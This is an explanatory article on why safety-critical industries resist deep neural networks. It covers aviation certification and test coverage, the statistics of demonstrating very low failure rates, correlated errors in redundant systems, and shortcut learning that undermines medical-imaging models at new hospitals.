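# Why safety-critical industries have resisted deep neural networks: opacity, the limits of test sets, and formal verification

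## How safety-critical software is approved, and what a neural network changes

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It moves aircraft control surfaces, brakes cars, doses drugs and shuts down chemical plants. Before anyone may use it, a regulator or assessor usually has to accept evidence that it will almost never fail dangerously. Engineers developed the rules for that evidence from the 1960s onwards, for systems that people design part by part and programs they write line by line.

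A deep neural network is a different kind of software. It computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical settings that a computer finds by working through examples. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices want networks because they recognise objects in images far better than hand-written programs do. The main evidence that a network works is usually its share of correct answers on a set of test examples, and nobody can tell from its settings why it gives a particular answer. Many safety engineers consider this too little evidence. Driverless taxis and medical-image readers that depend on networks are nonetheless in daily use, while aviation has been much slower to accept them.

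### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

In aviation, the more severe a failure's consequences, the less likely it must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts failures into five classes of severity. A "major" failure, which noticeably cuts safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure and 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, for a "catastrophic" one, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

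The figure began as a rough estimate. When British regulators set the safety standard for Concorde in the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking the total across every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and gave each an equal share of the target, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

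For industrial plants, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the same figure, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, as the lowest rate that anyone can claim for a protection system that works continuously or is often called on. To set the requirement for a particular system, engineers identify the plant's hazards, estimate the risk of each, and work out how far the system must reduce it.

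Nobody demonstrates such rates for software by running it and counting failures. A valve or relay wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a mistake in a program is present from the start and produces the same wrong output whenever the same circumstances arise. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it allows development assurance instead, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work is more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe. The case for approving a conventional program therefore depends heavily on how people developed and checked it.

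### One small function, from hazard to test

An aircraft's landing gear warning is an example of this chain. The hazard is a belly landing, in which the aircraft touches down with its wheels up. To prevent this, the US federal regulation *§ 25.729 Retracting mechanism* (eCFR) requires a continuous or repeating warning if the crew attempts to land while the gear is not locked down. The warning must sound early enough for the crew to lower the gear or break off the landing, and the designers must keep false alarms to a minimum. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Landing Gear Retracting Mechanism* (2011) lists the situations in which a careless design would give false alarms: a normal descent with the throttles closed, a take-off after an engine has failed, and special operations at low altitude with the wheels up.

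Engineers turn the requirement for a landing-gear warning into an exact rule. A much simplified version might read, "Sound the horn whenever the aircraft is below 800 feet, is descending, and has any wheel not locked down." Each part has a documented reason. At an ordinary descent of 700 feet a minute, 800 feet leaves the crew a little over a minute to act. The height condition keeps the horn silent during a normal descent from cruise, and the descent condition keeps it silent during a climb after take-off or in level flight near the ground.

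The design then specifies which sensors supply the height and what happens when two of them give different readings. A programmer writes the code, which may be only one line for the central decision, and a second engineer reviews that line against the requirement. Testers write tests from the requirement and record which part of it each test covers, a practice called traceability.

Finally, the team measures structural coverage, or how much of the code those tests exercised. NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that this step is needed because tests written from requirements cannot reveal a function that nobody asked for. If some of the code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

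Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the test-coverage measure for the most critical aircraft software. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A decision with *n* inputs generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination needs 2ⁿ.

For the horn, four tests out of a possible eight are enough:

| Below 800 feet | Descending | Gear not locked | Correct result |
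|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | horn sounds |
| no | yes | yes | silence |
| yes | no | yes | silence |
| yes | yes | no | silence |

Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" between the height and the descent. The test in the top row runs every line of the code and the horn sounds as it should, so a team that checked only whether each line had run would miss the mistake. The test in the next row exposes it, because the horn now sounds during any descent with the wheels up, at any height. The number of tests that MC/DC saves grows quickly with the number of conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that software from five aircraft units contained two logical expressions with 36 or more conditions. With 36 independent inputs, testing every combination at a hundred tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

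Three standards set out versions of this chain. DO-178C governs software in airborne systems. It sets objectives for planning, development and checking, and describes the evidence needed to show that each objective has been met. The FAA accepts it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). ISO 26262 governs the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. IEC 61508, whose general part is the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), governs such systems wherever they carry out safety functions, and is the basis for industry-specific standards, including ISO 26262.

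### How a deep neural network is made

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and then applies a non-linear function to the sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). For example, if a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.2, inputs of 3 and 2 give 1.5 − 2 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the unit outputs 0. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so it outputs 0.7.

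Many units side by side form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the inputs of the next. A layer computes *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of inputs, *W* the table of weights and *b* the list of constants. Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and connecting all of them to just 100 units takes about 15 million weights.

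Training sets the weights, which start out random. The computer runs a labelled example through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter that error, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. Engineers choose the examples, the number of layers and the measure of error, but not the weights.

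Developers divide their labelled examples into three parts. The training set drives the adjustments. The validation set serves for comparing versions of the network and deciding when to stop. The held-out test set stays locked away until the end, because a network can do well on examples it has in effect memorised, and because picking the version with the best validation score makes that score flattering. ("Validation" has an unrelated meaning in safety engineering, where it means checking that the requirements themselves are right.)

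Several measures summarise the result. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Sensitivity is the share of true cases, such as patients with a disease, that the network detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a network that flags 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy scans has a sensitivity, specificity and accuracy of 90%. A program that labels every scan healthy has a higher accuracy, 95%, even though it finds no tumours.

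Most networks output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a device in use has to work at one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee that its makers chose a good one.

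### Which links a trained network lacks

Finding pedestrians in a car's camera image is a job that calls for a neural network rather than hand-written code. Engineers can still complete the start of the chain by naming the hazard and requiring that the car brake for people in its path.

The trouble begins at the next step, when engineers have to make that requirement exact. Nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, and if anyone could, there would be little need for a network. Engineers use a set of labelled pictures in place of the detailed requirement. They can record the number of layers in the design documents, but they cannot give a reason for any particular weight, as the landing-gear engineers could for their 800 feet. A reviewer can confirm that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but that code is only a short loop. Nearly everything that matters about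 the network's behaviour is in the weights, which are millions of numbers like 0.0173, and the reviewer has no requirement to check them against.

Coverage measures also become less useful. Processing one picture runs essentially every line of the loop. It normally comes close to satisfying MC/DC too, because the code's main decision is whether a sum is above zero, and this single condition comes out both ways many times in one pass. A team could therefore report near-complete structural coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about whether the network does something unintended. Measuring coverage by combinations of ReLU states would be more thorough, but a network with only 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

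Engineers in aviation have concluded that machine learning needs a different development process. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) sets out a process meant as the core of a new aeronautical standard for machine learning. It also compares existing guidelines from aeronautics, cars and industry with the objectives drafted for that standard. Only three of the guidelines covered more than half of the objectives.

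### Two separate complaints

People often conflate two objections to neural networks. The first is that accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of safety. If a camera takes ten images a second, a network that misjudges one image in a thousand will get about 36 of the 36,000 images wrong every hour. Most of these errors would do no harm, and a car can catch many of them by comparing successive images, but the score is still very far from a figure like 10⁻⁹ per hour. It also describes only examples like those in the test set. The second objection is opacity, meaning that people cannot look inside the network and see why it answers as it does. The phrase "black box" blurs the two objections, because "black-box testing" means testing any software by its inputs and outputs alone, however readable the code is.

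Either complaint can be true without the other. A doctor's ten-line checklist for chest pain is easy to read, but if it was tested on only 200 patients from one hospital, the evidence for it is weak. Conversely, suppose someone trained a small network to replace the landing-gear rule, using the same three yes-or-no inputs. A reader might not be able to interpret its weights, but eight tests would show how it responds to every possible combination of inputs.

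The complaints also call for different remedies. More tests, and tests from more places, can strengthen the statistical evidence, but they leave the network as opaque as before. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact specification for every input in a defined set. It can establish facts about a network whose weights no person understands, provided that someone can write the specification. For a pedestrian detector, both complaints apply, and each makes the other worse. The landing-gear team could accept four tests because anyone could read the line of code they were testing, but with a network, testing has to provide the assurance that used to come partly from reading the code.

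## How many error-free tests a safety claim needs

Suppose a developer has an ideal test set, in which every image is drawn at random from the situations the network will encounter in service, every label is correct, and no image was used in training. Real test sets are seldom this representative, but the ideal case shows the most that testing alone could establish.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

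If *p* is the probability that a network gets a randomly drawn input wrong, it gets *n* independent inputs all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A network that errs once in 100 inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests without a mistake, so 100 clean tests are poor evidence that a network's error rate is below 1 in 100. Its chance of passing 299 tests is just under 5%. After 299 clean tests, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100, meaning that a network that errs at least that often would fail at least one of the 299 tests at least 95% of the time.

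For any confidence *C*, the tester needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number of tests:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, a tester needs roughly 3/*p* error-free tests for 95% confidence, and about 4.6/*p* for 99%. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same multiples for conventional programs assessed under IEC 61508.

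| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Clean tests, 99% confidence | Time to record the 95% set at 10 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 5 weeks |
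| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 461 million | 11 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 9.5 years |

These numbers apply only if the system makes no errors in testing. At 95% confidence, one error raises the number of tests required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*p*.

Tests on the scale of the upper rows are practical. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands (occasions on which a protection system has to act) on the software that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Small programs can be tested more thoroughly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that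 speed, 32 cores would need less than a day to try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags.

Ashmore's rig was fast because a computer checked the answers against a formal specification. A pedestrian detector has no such specification, so people have to label the test images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, put the labelling time at 5 to 90 minutes an image. Even at five minutes, the 3 million images needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in a million would take one person about 125 years of full-time work. The labels would also have to be nearly perfect, because Ladkin's conditions for using the formula require the tester to detect every failure. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the tester cannot confirm that a network errs only once in a million images.

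### From wrong images to accidents

Few networks make no mistakes on a large test set. A more typical result is 99% accuracy on 10,000 images, or 100 mistakes. The standard error of that score is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.2 points either way. The true error rate is therefore probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. This is a fairly precise estimate, but at 10 images a second, a 1% error rate means 360 mistakes an hour. Testing on more images would narrow the margin without reducing the number of mistakes. Even a perfect score on the same 10,000 images would be compatible with an error rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 11 mistakes an hour.

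A developer can fairly reply that an error on a single image rarely endangers anyone, since cars compare successive images and also use radar or laser sensors. Suppose a car overlooks a pedestrian only when its network misses that person in five consecutive images. If the network has a 1% chance of missing the person in each image and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion.

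That calculation is valid only if the misses are independent. Five images span about half a second, during which the pedestrian's clothing, the light and the background hardly change, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still there. If one miss makes another in the next image 90% likely, the probability of five in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 150. This is about 66 million times higher than the independent figure, even though the network's score on single images is the same. Independence is a safer assumption for separate sensors than for successive images from one camera, but heavy rain can degrade several sensors at once.

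Gottschalk and colleagues tried to allow for this when they estimated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception is safe enough. They started from German traffic data, which imply at least 250 million kilometres of driving for each fatal accident. In their most favourable case, an image counts as new evidence only after the car has moved 10 metres, which gives 25 billion images. They multiplied this by 3 for 95% confidence, by 10 because they assumed people would want automated cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, and by 2 because perception is only one of the things that can go wrong. The result is 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. They acknowledge that several of these factors are guesses, but without the tenfold safety factor the total would still be 150 billion.

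Instead of testing single images, testers could run the complete vehicle and count only the events that endanger someone. This is the better test because it needs no assumption about how errors in different images or sensors are related. However, it is measured in hours of operation, and it has to demonstrate the very low failure rate set by the safety analysis. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the formula requires 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure.

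### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did this calculation for flight software. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A flight-control program reads its inputs at least 10 times a second, so it handles at least 360,000 inputs in 10 hours. To meet the target, its failure probability on each input can be at most 10⁻⁹ / 360,000, or about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

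A program that just meets the target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. To keep the risk of rejecting a good program and the risk of accepting one ten times worse each at 5% or less, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take the 10,000 copies 342 years.

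Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that rarely receives input can be tested faster than it would run in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could meet the same standard after about 16 months of testing. Flight control and driving are at the other extreme because both require many decisions every second.

Developers fix the faults they find, and reliability-growth models use the record of past failures to predict how reliable the corrected program is. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each correction cuts the failure rate to about a quarter, so 23 corrections would reach the target. But the last fault would appear only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and the expected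 time to find it is 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the search times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continues unchanged.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures are found early. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. The latest correction may also have introduced a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the earlier test record contains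 no information about that.

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to relax the reliability requirement or to give up establishing it by experiment. Aviation in effect chose the second for software, relying on disciplined development. Littlewood and Strigini were unhappy with that choice because nobody had shown that good practice produces failure rates anywhere near 10⁻⁹. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they judged their earlier message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but it was then uncertain whether the simulator and the program that checked the test results were correct. They also rejected the fixed limits on demonstrable reliability that others had attributed to them, because the level that testers can demonstrate depends on the system.

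None of this work was about neural networks, and no flight-control program has passed a statistical test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ either. Requiring such a test would disqualify most of the software now flying, so the lack of one is not enough reason to reject a network. But a conventional program also comes with detailed requirements and readable code, so the case for its safety depends less on test results than the case for a network's does.

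### Whether redundant channels fail independently

If one program cannot be shown to be reliable enough, several moderately reliable ones might be reliable enough together. Engineers have long protected hardware this way. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that take a majority vote on every output. The vote is wrong only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the probability of a wrong vote is about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻¹² per input. At one input a second, the system has roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that hourly chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

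It is reasonable to assume that failures are independent when separate processors with separate power supplies wear out or break, but much less so when the failures come from mistakes in reasoning. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 0.07% of the time, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

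Separate teams often make similar mistakes, but their programs can also fail together because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood describes. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no version fails on them, while each version has a 10% chance of failing on the remaining 1%. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, even though neither team influenced the other. For a camera, the hard inputs might be pedestrians at dusk, half hidden behind parked cars.

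Experiments cannot show whether versions fail independently at the low failure rates that safety requires. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true rate were once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times worse, a test lasting a century would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the versions were independent. Measuring the joint failure rate directly takes as long as testing the whole system, so redundancy does not remove the original difficulty.

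Gottschalk and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs, and varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even the most dissimilar networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.60. If two networks each err with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the probability that both err is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 1%, two independent networks would both err on about 1 input in 10,000, while two with a correlation of 0.60 would both err on about 60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing each network a different view of the object worked better, though joint errors were still more common than independence predicts. Because the datasets were small and academic, the 0.60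 figure is not an estimate for a car's camera and radar, but it shows that training networks separately is not enough to justify multiplying their error rates.

Littlewood proposes a different kind of pairing that may support a stronger claim, in which a complex main system is backed by one so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and experts put the probability that the backup has any fault at 1 in 100. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the pair fails on at most about 1 demand in a million, even if a faulty backup would always fail together with the main system. Independence is easier to believe here because it does not require two complex programs to fail on different inputs. But a second large network could not serve as the backup, since nobody could credibly argue that it was free of faults.

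### What earlier evidence can save

The 3/*p* rule uses only the test results. Assessors usually know more about the system, and they can use Bayesian statistics to include that knowledge. Before the test, they assign probabilities to various failure rates, then use Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an assessor who has no useful prior knowledge. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), so after 1,000 failure-free hours it has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. They then ask what an assessor would have to believe in advance to conclude, from the same 1,000 hours, that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million. In one of their examples, the assessor has to put that chance at 46% before the test. The failure-free test raises it only to 50%,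 so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the assessor's prior belief.

The Bayesian approach looks more useful in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To claim with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least that safe, the classical formula requires 275 million miles without a fatality, a figure that the research organisation RAND had made well known. Zhao and colleagues suppose instead that the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. They cautiously assign the other 10% to a fatality rate just above the human one, the least favourable case, because fatality-free miles do least there to distinguish an unsafe car from a safe one.

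An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car is safe enough puts the odds at 9 to 1 before any driving. Reaching 95% confidence means raising those odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million, more than the classical formula gives.

A fourfold reduction in test miles is useful, but the gap is several orders of magnitude. The reduction also depends on the evidence for the 90% starting figure, which deserves at least as much scrutiny as the driving record, since an assessor who started at 95% would need no test miles at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. If the assessor has no grounds to believe in more than a hundredfold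 improvement, no amount of error-free driving will support a stronger claim.

Logs that record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions about safety, even when assessors try to interpret them pessimistically. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, which studied a monitor that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when there is danger. Their method assumes that successive decisions are independent, which they describe as an approximation at best.

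### Reused test sets and retrained networks

The formula assumes that the developer tests one finished network, once. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 2,995 images and keeps whichever makes no mistakes. If every version has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each has a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team would then report 95% confidence in a false claim. This is less likely if the versions tend to err on the same images, but the stated confidence would still be too high.

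A team that fixes its 20 candidates in advance can correct for this by allowing each only a twentieth of the 5% risk. The requirement then becomes ln(20 / 0.05) / *p*, or about 6/*p*, twice as many tests as for a single candidate. No such simple correction is available once developers change the training in response to the images the network got wrong. A good score on those images afterwards partly reflects that tuning, so it is weaker evidence of how the network will perform on new images.

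Retraining a network usually changes a great many weights slightly, and nobody can tell by inspection which of its previously correct answers have survived, whereas a reviewer can often work out which functions a correction to ordinary code could affect. Littlewood's cautious rule for safety-critical software is to treat a corrected program as new and count only the error-free tests since the correction. Under this rule, a network's count restarts at zero after every update.

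Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a less drastic rule would require. Suppose a car's maker releases a new version after the car has completed the 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% it needs about 170 million, far more than the original did, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version and only a weaker comparison links the new version to the old. The same reasoning applies when the software stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and is about to drive there in spring and summer. The old evidence counts only as far as an assessor can defend the belief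 that the new conditions are no worse.

### Why learning theory does not close the gap

Statistical learning theory appears to offer a way to avoid this testing. Its generalization bounds are mathematical limits on how much worse a trained network can do on new examples than on its training examples. With such a bound, the millions of images already used in training would count as evidence of safety.

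The simplest bound extends the correction for 20 versions. Training in effect picks one network out of all those its weights could represent, so the number of possible networks replaces the 20. A single layer with 15 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 480 million different forms. The natural logarithm of that number is about 333 million. The number of error-free examples required therefore grows from 3/*p* to about 333 million/*p*, and showing an error rate below 1 in 100 would take 33 billion training examples, all classified correctly. With a million examples, the upper limit on the error rate is 33,300%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

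The bound is so loose because it has to cover every network that training might have produced. A held-out test examines only the trained network, so the enormous logarithm drops out and 3/*p* remains. Researchers have found tighter bounds by measuring the complexity of the particular network, for example through the size of its weights, and some of these fall below 100%. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a review of these bounds for aircraft use, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024). The review lists misreading bounds based on the size of the weights as a common pitfall, because some of these measures correlate negatively with performance on new data. A developer who relied on one could choose the worse network. Even a proven error limit of 1%, for inputs drawn from the same source as the training examples, would allow the network to be wrong on 360 images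 an hour.

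## Why accuracy on medical images falls outside the test set

The arithmetic of error-free tests assumes that test images are a random sample of the images a network will process in use, which is rarely true in medical imaging. Developers usually take their training and test images from the same hospital or small group of hospitals, so the test score estimates the network's accuracy on other images from those hospitals. Other hospitals have different scanners, patients and ways of recording diagnoses. Researchers call such a difference between test inputs and real inputs a distribution shift.

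External validation, testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data, measures the drop in accuracy directly. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, cite a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology. On external data, 81% of the algorithms did worse, and for nearly a quarter, AUC fell by at least 0.10.

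### How a network learns the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Training does not discourage shortcuts, because it adjusts the weights to reduce error, and relying on text in the corner of an X-ray may reduce error as much as relying on a shadow on the lung. Held-out images from the same source contain the same text, so the shortcut raises the test score too.

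In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier radiology study that had checked whether a network's accuracy held at other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

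Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital's images, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. A network can do better on the pooled images than on either hospital's images only if it gains something from telling the hospitals apart. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of about 0.86, the average of those two shares (Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861).

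Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which of the two hospitals an image came from, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures have wide margins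 of error, but all four unequal mixtures raised the AUC at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

The problem can also arise within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department had scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the make of scanner as a shortcut for predicting it.

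A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some researchers trained networks on data in which every COVID-19 image came from one collection and every other image from another. A network could get a perfect score just by recognising the collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington trained networks in the same way and tested them on images from elsewhere. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the networks did well on held-out images from the original collections, but their accuracy fell by half on the outside images. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for networks trained on images from a single region, where the team expected fewer shortcuts.

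The team looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most influence the output. Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the picture. As a more direct check, the team swapped the written markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and found that the networks' performance depended on them. The team examined hundreds of networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, and found that better data improved results much more than better network design. DeGrave thought that few or no hospitals were using such networks to treat patients, since hospitals had laboratory tests for the virus.

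### Why a good ranking can come with a useless alarm

More recent external validations have found smaller losses on average, with some severe exceptions. Suleman and colleagues found only six studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that tested a diagnostic network for CT or MRI scans both internally and externally. AUC fell by a median of about 0.03 in the external tests. However, the specificity of one network that detects broken necks fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed. That study had only 100 patients, and all six studies were retrospective. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 records and rejected 211 for lack of external validation.

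In a larger test published in November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two networks of different designs on the NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC across shared findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise probably reflects better labels, since panels of radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

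The alarm thresholds transferred much less well. With thresholds tuned on NIH data, the same network detected 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one image out of 121. Its AUC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82, because images with edema still tended to score higher than images without it. But nearly all the edema images scored below the threshold, which AUC does not take into account. For other findings, sensitivity rose. The second network's sensitivity to collapsed lung tissue, for example, went from 49.5% to 70.0%.

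### Models that answer without the image

Developers of multimodal models, which accept both text and images, often report scores on multiple-choice medical questions that include an image. A model can use the wording of such a question to answer it without relying on the image. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models on six sets of these questions. The models averaged 62.6% correct with the image and 54.0% without it. Even when they saw only the answer choices, they got 29.7% right.

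Part of the explanation is that the correct choice is sometimes the longest or most detailed. Wang and colleagues edited 306 questions of this kind to even out the lengths while keeping the medical content, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points. They then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer such clues, and accuracy on these without the image was 5.2%. Random guessing would score higher, so their selection probably favoured questions that models get wrong without the image.

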